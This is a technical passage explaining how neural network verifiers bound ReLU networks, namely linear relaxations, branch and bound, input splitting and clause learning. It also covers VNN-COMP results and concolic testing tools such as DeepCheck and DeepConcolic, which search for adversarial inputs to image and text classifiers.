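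CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) use the same upper line but choose α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and α = 0 otherwise. Of the two slopes, this choice gives the smaller area between the lines. In the example, α₂ = 1 and α₄ = 0, so the lower bound becomes 2a − 2, whose minimum of 1.6 is exact. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) treats the two methods as one because they are so similar.

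In deeper networks, CROWN starts from the neuron to be bounded and works backwards. It writes the neuron's sum in terms of the previous layer's outputs, replaces each output with one of its two lines, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, an output with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and one with a negative coefficient its lower line. For a lower bound it is the other way round. The result is an affine function Ax + c. On a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε, its minimum is

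Ax̂ − |A|ε + c,

where |A| contains the absolute values of A. For 2a − 2 in the example, a has centre 2.4 and half-width 0.6, so the minimum is 4.8 − 1.2 − 2 = 1.6. The whole calculation consists of matrix operations, which graphics processors (GPUs) can perform for many neurons at once.

ReluVal and Neurify are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the leading complete verifiers have converged on propagating pairs of linear bounds. Plain intervals remain the usual choice for training networks to be easy to verify, because interval bounds are easier to optimise.

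### Better slopes

The rule sets α for each neuron separately, so it can give a much looser bound than intervals do. With 1.8 ≤ a ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 2, the sum for x2 ranges from −2.2 to 2 and the sum for x4 from −2 to 2.2. The rule now sets α₂ = 0 and α₄ = 1, and the lower bound for y1 becomes 4b − 2. Its minimum is −2, while intervals give −0.2.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them to improve the bound, in the same way that training adjusts weights. On this box, the lower bound for y1 is

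−0.2 + 1.8(α₂ − α₄).

Increasing α₂ and decreasing α₄ raises the lower bound until it reaches 1.6, the true minimum, at α₂ = 1 and α₄ = 0. The number of unstable neurons falls from three to two. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the engine can stop optimising at any time.

The best slopes depend on the quantity being bounded, so the engine would ideally optimise a separate set for every bound of every neuron. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) notes that hidden neurons usually outnumber output neurons by several orders of magnitude. Existing verifiers therefore compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the start, and then optimise only the output bounds.

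The engine can reuse these stored bounds when it later considers a smaller box, because their affine functions are still valid there. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds for each smaller box, while evaluating the stored functions takes 0.3 seconds. The quicker method gives looser bounds because it keeps the old lines for the unstable neurons.

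### Linear programs for single neurons

An engine can also bound each neuron's sum by solving two LPs, one to minimise it and one to maximise it, subject to the relaxations of all earlier neurons. It processes the layers in order so that each layer's LPs can use the tighter bounds from earlier layers. For y1 on the box 1.8 ≤ a ≤ 3, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1.2, the LPs give bounds of 1.6 and 4.8, the same as CROWN. The upper bound exceeds the true maximum of 4 because the LPs still allow every point in the triangles of x2 and x4.

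*An analysis of optimization problems* compared bounds from LPs with bounds from intervals on 1,080 networks with two inputs and one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. A third of the networks used ordinary ReLUs, and the rest used a version with an upper limit. The average distance between the bounds was 0.54 times as large with LPs as with intervals. LPs also raised the share of neurons identified as stable by 5.5 percentage points, and an optimisation solver that used the LP bounds took 0.57 times as long to find the network's minimum. However, the solver did not finish many more instances within its limit of 300 seconds. In a network with ten hidden layers, the LP bounds in the last layer were about two orders of magnitude smaller than the interval bounds, but they still grew exponentially from layer to layer.

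Solving time improved more than one might expect from the rise in stable neurons. Tighter bounds also help where a neuron remains unstable, because they make its triangle relaxation smaller.

The disadvantage is that two LPs per neuron scale badly to deep and large networks, as *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) points out. *DCEmbed* (2026) reports that the preparation can take a substantial amount of time even with a limit of 0.1 seconds per LP. At that limit, a network with 10,000 neurons could need 2,000 seconds before the engine follows its first path. Replacing the triangles with exact 0/1 encodings gives even tighter bounds, but *An analysis of optimization problems* concludes that computing them soon takes more time than they save.

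Zhou and colleagues compared their specialised GPU method for improving bounds using additional linear constraints with a commercial LP solver. The LP solver took 2.47 seconds per round even when stopped after ten iterations, while the GPU method took 0.0028 seconds and produced similarly accurate bounds. The GPU method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025.

### How many neurons are unstable

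The number of unstable neurons depends strongly on the size of the input region. For the small network, take boxes around (3, 0) in which a and b can each change by at most r:

| r | Unstable according to intervals | Actually unstable | Resulting limit on paths (intervals) | Feasible paths with positive area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 5 | 64 | 4 |
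| 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 128 | 11 |

The jump after r = 0.9 is large because the box reaches the borders of x1, x2, x3, x4 and y2 all at once when r exceeds 1. In larger networks the borders are at many different distances, so the number rises more gradually. The last two columns show that many infeasible paths can remain even when we know exactly which neurons are unstable.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, used α,β-CROWN to measure the share of unstable neurons in image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its full range. The first three networks in the table were trained adversarially, using inputs designed to cause errors, and the last was trained using interval bounds.

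| Network | Unstable neurons | Images that resisted attack | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 16.74% | 63.00% | 36.70% |
| ConvBig | 17.75% | 73.98% | 1.5% |
| ConvHuge | 17.32% | 74.06% | 0.2% |
| CNN-B, interval training | 1.45% | 51.78% | 49.50% |

The first three networks have almost the same share of unstable neurons, but with a limit of 300 seconds per image, the verifier proved far fewer images robust for the larger ones. One likely reason is that the same share means more unstable neurons in a larger network, and the number of possible paths depends on how many there are.

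Han and Kim also tested a larger permitted change on versions of CNN-B in which they replaced some ReLUs with affine functions. The share of unstable neurons was 5.08 percent for changes of up to 2/255 and 14.27 percent for up to 8/255. They trained a separate network for each limit, so the size of the region alone does not explain the difference.

The effect of depth is less clear. Bounds widen from layer to layer, and every unstable neuron adds an error that later layers can amplify. But a wide range makes a neuron unstable only if it includes zero, and training influences where the ranges lie. Das and colleagues examined networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, each under a thousand changes to the same image. In most of them, the set of unstable neurons varied greatly between changes in the first layer and much less in later layers. An engine therefore cannot assume that a first-layer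 neuron that is stable for one set of inputs is also stable for another.

In large networks, even a small share of unstable neurons leaves too many paths to follow one by one. Zhou and colleagues describe a network with 6,244 hidden neurons, of which between 800 and 1,600 are unstable. Bounds show that at least 74 percent of the neurons need no branch, but the rest still allow at least 2⁸⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than 10²⁴⁰.

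## Splitting neurons one at a time and cutting off proved branches

Branch and bound explores the symbolic execution tree from the top, computes a bound at every node, and abandons a subtree as soon as the bound proves the property for all the paths in it. This also skips paths that real inputs take, whereas discarding infeasible paths removes only those that no input takes.

### The loop

Suppose the engine has to prove that the output never exceeds some limit. A subproblem consists of the input region and the neurons whose states the engine has fixed so far. The engine keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem with no neuron fixed, and repeats these steps:

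1. It takes a subproblem from the list and computes an upper bound on the output, with a relaxation for every unstable neuron.
2. If the bound does not exceed the limit, the property holds on every path in the subproblem, and the engine drops it. It also drops subproblems that contain no inputs.
3. Otherwise it runs the network on one or more inputs from the subproblem, such as the one where the relaxation reaches its maximum. If the output exceeds the limit, the engine has found a counterexample and stops.
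4. If not, it chooses an unstable neuron and replaces the subproblem with two new ones, in which this neuron is on and off, respectively.

The property holds once the list is empty. *A Unified View* and later papers use the opposite convention, where the engine must show that a minimum is positive. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes that a subproblem's bound is always at least as tight as its parent's. The loop ends at the latest when every neuron's state is fixed, because an LP can then solve the subproblem exactly.

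Take the small network with −4 ≤ a ≤ 4 and −2 ≤ b ≤ 2, and the claim that the output never exceeds 0. All seven neurons are unstable, and 12 feasible paths have positive area. The sum for y2 is x1 − 6, which ranges from −6 to 2, so the triangle relaxation gives y2 ≤ x1/4. In the same way, y3 ≤ x4/4. The output is therefore at most

−y1 + ¾(x1 + x4), where y1 ≥ 0 and y1 ≥ x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2.

This reaches 1.5 when x1 + x4 = 2 and x2 = x3 = 0, for example at the input (0, ½). The true output there is 0, so the engine has neither a proof nor a counterexample, and it splits y2.

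If y2 is on, x1 must be at least 6. Then a + 2b ≥ 6, which shrinks the box to 2 ≤ a ≤ 4, 1 ≤ b ≤ 2. In this box y1 is on and y3 is off, so the output is

−(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2) + 3(x1 − 6) = 2·x1 − 16 − x2 − x3 − x4.

Since x1 is at most 8 and the other values are never negative, the output is at most 0. The engine never had to find out whether x2 or x4 is on. If y2 is off, the bound is still 1.5, and the engine splits y3:

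| Subproblem | Upper bound | Feasible paths in it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 1.5 | 12 |
| y2 on | 0, proved | 2 |
| y2 off | 1.5 | 10 |
| y2 off, y3 off | 0, proved | 8 |
| y2 off, y3 on | 0, proved | 2 |

When y2 and y3 are both off, the output is −y1, which cannot be positive on any of the eight paths. The proof therefore needs two splits and three subproblems instead of 12 paths.

### How small and how large the tree can be

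The 100-layer tent-map network has 2¹⁰⁰ feasible paths, but proving that its output never exceeds 1 takes no splits. If the value h entering a layer lies between 0 and 1, the sum of the second neuron is h − ½. The lower line with slope ½ gives ReLU(h − ½) ≥ ½(h − ½), so the layer's output is at most 2h − 2(h − ½) = 1. The upper line gives ReLU(h − ½) ≤ h/2, so the output is at least 2h − 2h = 0. The next layer therefore also receives a value between 0 and 1, and the same argument applies to it.

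The size of the tree thus depends on the property as well as the network. In the worst case, n unstable neurons still produce 2ⁿ subproblems at the bottom of the tree. If the tree always stayed polynomial in size and each bound took polynomial time to compute, branch and bound would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the tree as growing exponentially, and verifiers as limiting this growth by tightening the bounds after each split. Tighter bounds can make more neurons stable, as happened with y1 and y3 after the split on y2.

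As in path enumeration, search order matters mainly when the property is false. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents ABONN, a tool whose choice of the next subproblem is guided by how likely a subproblem is to contain a counterexample. Its search is modeled on Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs.

### Reluplex and Marabou

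In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the idea of splitting as late as possible. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method that solves LPs by moving from one candidate solution to another. It treats a neuron's sum s and its output y as two separate variables and at first leaves out the requirement that y = ReLU(s).

Simplex might return a solution that satisfies all the linear constraints but has s = −3 and y = 1 for some neuron, which violates the ReLU's rule y = max(0, s). Reluplex repairs this by setting either y to 0 or s to 1. The change may violate a linear constraint, so simplex runs again, which may break another ReLU. A solution that satisfies all the linear constraints and all the ReLUs is a counterexample. If the linear constraints alone have no solution, the property holds in this subproblem.

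Reluplex's repairs can cycle, so it counts how often it has repaired each ReLU and splits a ReLU only when the count exceeds a fixed threshold (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). Many ReLUs never reach that threshold. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* interprets the whole procedure as branch and bound, with the repairs serving as a search for a counterexample and the relaxed constraints taking the place of the bound.

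Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, distributes the subproblems over several processors. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes an encoding that lets LP-based verifiers split neurons with little computation. For every neuron with input s and output y, it adds a non-negative variable d = y − s. The verifier then sets s ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 to make the neuron active, or s ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0 to make it inactive. A split therefore changes only the bounds of existing variables and adds no equations. Because the tree can still grow exponentially, such verifiers split rarely and put more effort into deducing tighter bounds.

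### Putting the splits into the bound

Solving an LP at every node is slow, so *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced α-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on a GPU for many subproblems in parallel. After a split, the engine can replace the neuron's two lines with its exact formula, but the linear bounds ignore the condition that the split places on the inputs.

In the earlier verification example, with 2 ≤ a ≤ 8 and −½ ≤ b ≤ ½, suppose the claim is now that the output never falls below −13. A good slope would prove this without a split, but here the engine has already split y2, the only unstable neuron. Over the whole box, the minimum is −14 for −2a + 2, the output when y2 is off, and −17 for a + 6b − 16, the output when y2 is on. Neither bound proves the claim, and there is no neuron left to split. Both minima are irrelevant because they occur at inputs outside their own subproblems. For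 example, −2a + 2 reaches −14 at (8, −½), but y2 is on there.

β-CROWN solves this by including the split condition in the bound. With y2 off, 6 − a − 2b is at least 0, so subtracting a multiple of it can only lower the result:

output ≥ −2a + 2 − β(6 − a − 2b)  for every β ≥ 0.

For β = 2 the right side is 4b − 10, which is at least −12. With y2 on, subtracting 1·(a + 2b − 6) from the output also gives 4b − 10. Both halves now satisfy the claim, and −12 is the true minimum. The engine can optimise the β values together with the slopes α. Including the conditions makes the method complete, and the calculation can still run efficiently on a GPU.

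### Choosing which neuron to split

If the engine in the first example splits x1 instead of y2, the bound remains 1.5 in both halves. The engine then has to split y3 in one half and both y2 and y3 in the other, so it examines nine subproblems instead of five. In a large tree, a poor choice near the top can double the work below it.

According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the ideal neuron to split is the one that minimises the total time spent on bounds, which the number of subproblems often approximates well. Most verifiers estimate how splitting each candidate would affect the bounds, because trying every candidate would take 2,000 bound computations per split with 1,000 unstable neurons.

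*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes one such estimate. The engine stores linear bounds for every candidate neuron in terms of the network's inputs. To assess a split, it updates that neuron's lines and substitutes the stored bounds for the values the neuron depends on, so it doesn't have to work back through all the earlier layers to reach the inputs. The method also works for activation functions other than ReLU, for which the engine must also choose the split point. *Learning to Split* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error which neuron to split.

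### Splitting the inputs instead

An engine can also split the input region, usually by cutting the range of one input in half. The smaller boxes have tighter bounds and fewer unstable neurons. In the first example, halving takes at least three splits (b at 0, b at 1, then a at 0), while splitting neurons took two.

Splitting inputs works well for networks with few of them, but halving each of d inputs once produces 2ᵈ boxes. ACAS Xu, with five inputs, needs 32 boxes, and a small image with 784 inputs needs 2⁷⁸⁴. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

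Halving can also fail with only two inputs. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example

ReLU(p) + ReLU(q − p), with p and q between 0 and 1.

This network computes the larger of p and q, so its output never exceeds 1. However often the engine halves the ranges, one box still contains the corner p = q = 1, and the second neuron is unstable in that box. If the box has sides of length δ, the triangle relaxation allows an output as high as 1 + δ/2. The engine could therefore prove a limit of 1.01 after enough halvings, but never the limit of 1. A single cut along the line p = q lets it prove the limit of 1, because the output is q on one side and p on the other.

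Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such diagonal cuts in the input space. It takes the linear lower and upper bounds of an unstable neuron and creates up to three subproblems. In the first, the lower bound is at least 0, so the neuron is on; in the second, the upper bound is at most 0, so it is off; in the third, 0 lies between the bounds, and the neuron may remain unstable. DCut then changes the coordinate system to make one axis perpendicular to the cut, so ordinary bound propagation can use the new condition. Its LPs involve only the inputs and the cuts, not the whole network.

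On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53 percent of the instances than ReluVal, which halves input ranges. In one case it needed 17,532 instead of 621,592, and in another 64 instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.58 percent of the instances, because solving the LPs takes time. Hjort and Rezine also do not guarantee that the procedure terminates. ReluVal is no longer state of the art, so the comparison shows the advantage of diagonal cuts over halving, but not how DCut compares with current verifiers.

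### Learning from dead ends

Different parts of the tree often fail for the same reason. *Reluplex* already identified conflict analysis, a technique from solvers for logical formulas, as a way to reduce splitting. These solvers record the combination of choices that led to a dead end and avoid it from then on.

In the first example, suppose the engine splits x1 first, a poor choice. In the half where x1 is off, it proves the subproblem with y3 on. That proof uses only the state of y3, so no counterexample anywhere in the box can have y3 on. The engine records this as the clause "y3 is off". It can then fix y3 immediately when it reaches the half where x1 is on, which reduces the total from nine subproblems to seven. The clause has to be as short as possible, because a longer one such as "x1 is on or y3 is off" would be true but would not help in the half where x1 is on.

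NeuralSAT combines this kind of clause learning with linear bounds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying rule. Once the bounds show that no input with a given partial pattern can violate the property, the engine cuts off every branch that extends that pattern. The ruled-out pattern, called a conflict, remains ruled out if the engine later checks the same property on a smaller input region, so the engine can skip those branches there too.

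Recent versions of α,β-CROWN turn dead ends into cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities. Let z be 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, as in the MILP encoding. If no counterexample can have all the neurons in a set P on and all those in a set Q off, then

(sum of z over P) − (sum of z over Q) ≤ (number of neurons in P) − 1.

For example, x1 and x3 are never both on, so z₁ + z₃ ≤ 1. This cut excludes fractional values such as z₁ = z₃ = 0.8, which a relaxation would otherwise allow. A cut can tighten the bound of every subproblem, even when all its neurons are still open, whereas a clause takes effect only after the engine has fixed enough of its neurons. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives such cuts from already proved subproblems and shows that removing unnecessary neurons from P and Q makes a cut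 stronger. The bound computation includes each cut with a multiplier, much as β-CROWN includes split conditions.

### Dividing the network by layers

Branch and bound on a GPU can run out of memory before it runs out of time. CoVeNN, a tool from 2025, addresses this by cutting the network into consecutive parts and verifying them separately. It first proves that the outputs of one part stay within certain ranges, then assumes only those ranges when it analyses the next part. The path counts of the parts add up instead of multiplying, so cutting the small network between its layers gives at most 16 + 8 = 24 paths instead of 128. In the first example, the only fact the engine needs about the first layer is that x1 to x4 each lie between 0 and 8, because the second layer satisfies the claim for all such values.

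The ranges ignore how the values depend on each other, so they are often too wide. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* explains how CoVeNN tightens them:

1. It computes wide ranges that are certainly valid, say −5 to 5 for one neuron.
2. It searches for inputs that make the neuron's value as small or as large as possible, and finds −2 to 2.
3. It tries to prove a range in between, such as −3 to 3. If this fails, the verifier's bounds still show how far the range must widen, for example to −4 to 4.
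4. It passes the new range on to the next part and repeats the process up to four times.

The tests covered 140 robustness properties of seven image networks, with one hour per property and 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. CoVeNN proved 95 properties, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT and 11 for α,β-CROWN on their own. Without step 3, CoVeNN proved 45. The deepest network had 110 layers and about a million neurons. CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties by dividing it into three parts, while the other two tools ran out of memory.

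On smaller networks that fit into memory, CoVeNN did about as well as the verifiers it builds on, so its gain comes mainly from using less memory, not from a smaller search tree. CoVeNN is sound if the underlying verifier is, but it is not complete. It either proves a property or gives up, without reporting counterexamples.

### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP runs all tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance is one property of one network, with a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in the main track and NeuralSAT solved 2,437. In 2025 and 2026, the best tools ran branch and bound on GPUs.

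Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94 percent). It proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT solved 2,679 instances and NeuralSAT 2,637.

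| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor images, tiny camera movements | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 210 s | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
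| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The three benchmarks with the lowest shares are harder partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, left out instances that simple linear bounds can prove. The transformers also contain functions that are not piecewise linear. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but that benchmark largely excludes instances with known counterexamples, so it is a poor test for false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere.

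Such answers are not rare. NeuralSAT gave 94, 86 of them on a benchmark for sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark designed to test soundness with counterexamples that standard attacks miss.

One benchmark encodes logical formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, solved all 100 instances. So even networks like those in the NP-completeness proof are not always hard in practice.

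Networks trained specifically to be verifiable still cause many timeouts. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994, or 5 percent. For CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 2/255, the rate was 6.6 percent for a standard network and 14.3 percent for a wider one. For changes of up to 8/255, it was about 1.3 percent for both sizes. Kaulen had trained separate networks for the larger changes, so these were not harder to verify, but those networks classified only about 57 percent of the unchanged images correctly, compared with about 84 percent for the networks trained for the smaller changes. The competition used 60 instances from this collection, deliberately including 18 that had timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

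### Large networks and hard problems

The number of parameters poorly predicts how many splits a proof needs. The network in the drone benchmark has just 275 parameters, but only two tools solved more than nine of the 80 instances. The proof has to cover whole rings of states around the controller's target. For VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, four tools solved at least 15 of the 18 instances. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons little room to switch between active and inactive. The indoor images involve camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

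A baseline tool called SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and computes α-CROWN bounds, but never splits. It solved 149 of 150 instances for malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, but only 92 of 186 for ACAS Xu, whose networks are about a hundredth of that size. Across the whole main track, it proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which uses the same library for its bounds. Splitting probably accounts for much of this difference, though α,β-CROWN also has cutting planes and supports more types of network.

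A tool called ReluSplitter can make a network harder to verify without changing what the network computes. It rewrites the network so that some stable neurons become unstable, which gives the verifier more neurons to split. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances and SuperSimple solved 52.

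## Following the path of one concrete input

Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on one concrete input and records the symbolic path condition for the path taken. The input's values determine the outcome of every test, so the execution never forks. Unlike branch and bound, which can settle many paths together but must account for all of them, concolic execution doesn't have to cover every path. Programmers have tested ordinary software this way since the tools DART and CUTE appeared in 2005.

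### One path and one query

The recorded path gives the engine one path condition and one affine function per output. A solver can then look for another input that satisfies the same path condition but receives a different label.

Suppose again that the small network assigns inputs to two classes, depending on whether its output is positive. For the input (3, 2) the output is −3. Keep a = 3 and treat b as unknown. On this path x1, x4, y1 and y2 are on, and the path condition reduces to 1.5 < b ≤ 4.5. The output is

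−(4b − 2) + 3(2b − 3) = 2b − 7,

which is positive for b > 3.5. The input (3, 4), with output 1, therefore lies on the same path but belongs to the other class.

The work depends on the length of the path, not the number of paths, because the engine records at most one inequality per neuron, whether the program has 128 paths or 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It runs the network once and stores a constant and one coefficient per unknown for each neuron, instead of a single number. With one unknown, this roughly doubles the arithmetic of an ordinary run. Each inequality in that case limits the unknown to one side of some number, so the path condition is an interval.

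### DeepCheck

The single-pixel attack on a handwritten 3 came from DeepCheck, a tool that Gopinath and colleagues introduced in 2018. Their network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and four layers of ten neurons, the last of which outputs a score for each digit. It classifies 92 percent of images correctly. Its 30 ReLUs allow about a billion paths, and DeepCheck analyses one path per image.

Even one path can be slow with general-purpose tools. Gopinath and colleagues report that an ordinary concolic engine can take a considerable time to build a single path condition, and that one symbolic variable can be enough to strain a solver, because the formulas are simple but very long. DeepCheck avoids this by updating the coefficients directly as it runs the network. It then makes one or two pixels symbolic and gives the solver Z3 three groups of constraints:

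- the path condition of the original image;
- inequalities that make the score of some other digit the highest;
- the permitted range of each symbolic pixel.

The coefficients also help decide which pixels to try first. A pixel's coefficient in the winning digit's score is the derivative of that score with respect to the pixel. DeepCheck can rank pixels by this coefficient, by its absolute value, or by the coefficient times the pixel's current value. For the image of the 3, only one of the 784 pixels allows an attack. It ranks 21st by coefficient times value, 169th by coefficient and 254th by absolute value. A search that scans the image from the top left corner reaches it on the 346th try.

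For two-pixel attacks, DeepCheck took the 39 highest-ranked pixels (5 percent of the image), which form 741 pairs. For the image of a 3, 93 of these pairs allowed an attack. One pixel is sufficient on its own, and its pairs with the other 38 pixels account for 38 of the 93, so only the remaining 55 are new.

Gopinath and colleagues tested one image of each digit:

| Digit | Attackable pixels | Tries in scan order | Tries in ranked order | Two-pixel attacks | Of these, without an attackable pixel |
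|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 1 | 548 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 6 | 198 | 87 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 19 | 48 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 21 | 93 | 55 |
| 4 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 260 | 114 |
| 5 | 36 | 103 | 1 | 463 | 100 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 2 | 287 | 186 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 1 | 651 | 75 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 19 | 111 | 36 |
| 9 | 3 | 240 | 13 | 171 | 96 |

When pixels were tried in order of coefficient times value, finding a first attack on each of the ten images took 84 tries in total, compared with 2,862 in scan order. Scan order is a weak baseline because it begins in the empty margin of the image, but a random order would still take about 1,970 tries on average. The ranking misses some attacks because a black pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0 however large its coefficient is. For the image of the 7, the top 10 percent of the ranking contained 23 of the 47 attackable pixels, and the top 30 percent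 contained the same 23.

*Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also applies DeepCheck to a network that classifies 30-word excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative with 76 percent accuracy. Each word enters the network as a vector of 30 numbers. The solver returns new vectors, which usually match no word, so the tool substitutes the nearest real words and runs the network again. The substitution can move the text to a different path, which makes some attacks fail. For seven of eleven texts, changing the highest-ranked words first took fewer replacements than changing random words, but it took more for the other four.

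### What a failed search proves

If the solver finds no solution, Gopinath and colleagues call this a proof that the network is robust to changes in the chosen inputs, but the proof is valid only for inputs with the same activation pattern. For example, for the small network at (3, 0), again with b unknown, the path condition is −1.5 < b < 1.5. The output is −4 throughout this range, so no value of b on this path changes the class. Changing b to 4, which is outside this range, does change the class.

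For comparison, they also attacked the same image of a 3 with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts many pixels at once in the direction that most increases the network's error. The resulting image had a very different activation pattern, which shows that attacks also exist on other paths. This does not contradict their claim about one or two pixels, since the attack changed almost every pixel of the digit, but a one-pixel change can also cross into another region.

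A full proof for a given pixel would have to cover every path the image can take as that pixel varies. For two-pixel attacks, it would also have to cover all 306,936 pairs of pixels, not just 741. DeepCheck therefore finds attacks rather than proving that none exist, and every attack it finds is real, apart from rounding errors.

### Moving to other paths

Concolic testing reaches new paths by negating a condition. If a run produced the conditions φ₁, …, φₙ in order, the engine can keep the first i − 1, replace φᵢ with its negation, and use the solver to find an input that satisfies them. That input follows the old path up to the i-th test and then takes the other branch. The engine runs the program on this input, records the new conditions, and repeats the process.

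With b unknown, the path of (3, 0) has five conditions that involve b. Negating the condition for x1 gives b ≤ −1.5, where the class stays the same. Negating the condition for x2 gives b ≥ 1.5, and the solver might return b = 2. The other three negations contradict earlier conditions. A run on (3, 2) still gives a negative output, but a DeepCheck query on its path finds b = 4. Negating the condition for y3 on that path also works, since it gives b > 4.5, and the output at b = 5 is 6.

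Path explosion appears here as a growing queue of pending queries, because each run can add one for every condition it records. The engine can stop at any time and keep the inputs it has found, but it will not have checked the paths whose queries are still in the queue.

**DeepConcolic** uses negation to build a set of test inputs. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the observation that no test set can cover all activation patterns of a practical network. They therefore choose a shorter list of requirements, called a coverage criterion. The coverage of a test set is the percentage of requirements it meets. Three of their criteria concern single neurons or pairs:

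| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Some test switches the neuron on |
| Sign-sign coverage | Two tests differ in the state of one neuron and of one neuron in the next layer, while the rest of the first neuron's layer stays the same |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Some test pushes the neuron's sum above a given upper bound, and another pushes it below a lower bound |

To switch on a neuron that has been off in every test so far, DeepConcolic picks the existing test in which the neuron came closest to switching on. It then solves an LP that keeps all neurons in earlier layers in the states they had in that test and requires the target neuron to be on. Among the solutions, it takes the input closest to that test.

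Unlike the general scheme, this LP places no conditions on the target's neighbours in the same layer, since they do not affect its sum. From (3, 0) in the small network, the general scheme cannot switch on x4 in one step, because it keeps x2 on, and x2 and x4 cannot both be on. DeepConcolic can, and finds an input just beyond (2, 1). But to switch on y3, it has to start from a test other than (3, 0), because x4 is off there and the sum for y3 is −6 on the whole path.

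Sun and colleagues tested one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, whose sizes they do not give, with a limit of 12 hours on a 24-core machine. Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic reached the following neuron coverage:

| What the tool keeps small | Dataset | Neuron coverage | Tests that were adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | MNIST | 97.60% | 13.93% |
| Largest change to any pixel | CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 0.79% |
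| Number of changed pixels | MNIST | 95.91% | 0.53% |
| Number of changed pixels | CIFAR-10 | 98.63% | 5.59% |

DeepXplore, an earlier tool that follows gradients instead of solving constraints, reached 78 to 83 percent coverage but finished in seconds. Some of DeepConcolic's adversarial images differ from the original by the smallest possible amount, either one brightness level or one pixel. On MNIST, the two distance measures gave almost the same coverage, but the share of adversarial tests differed by a factor of 26.

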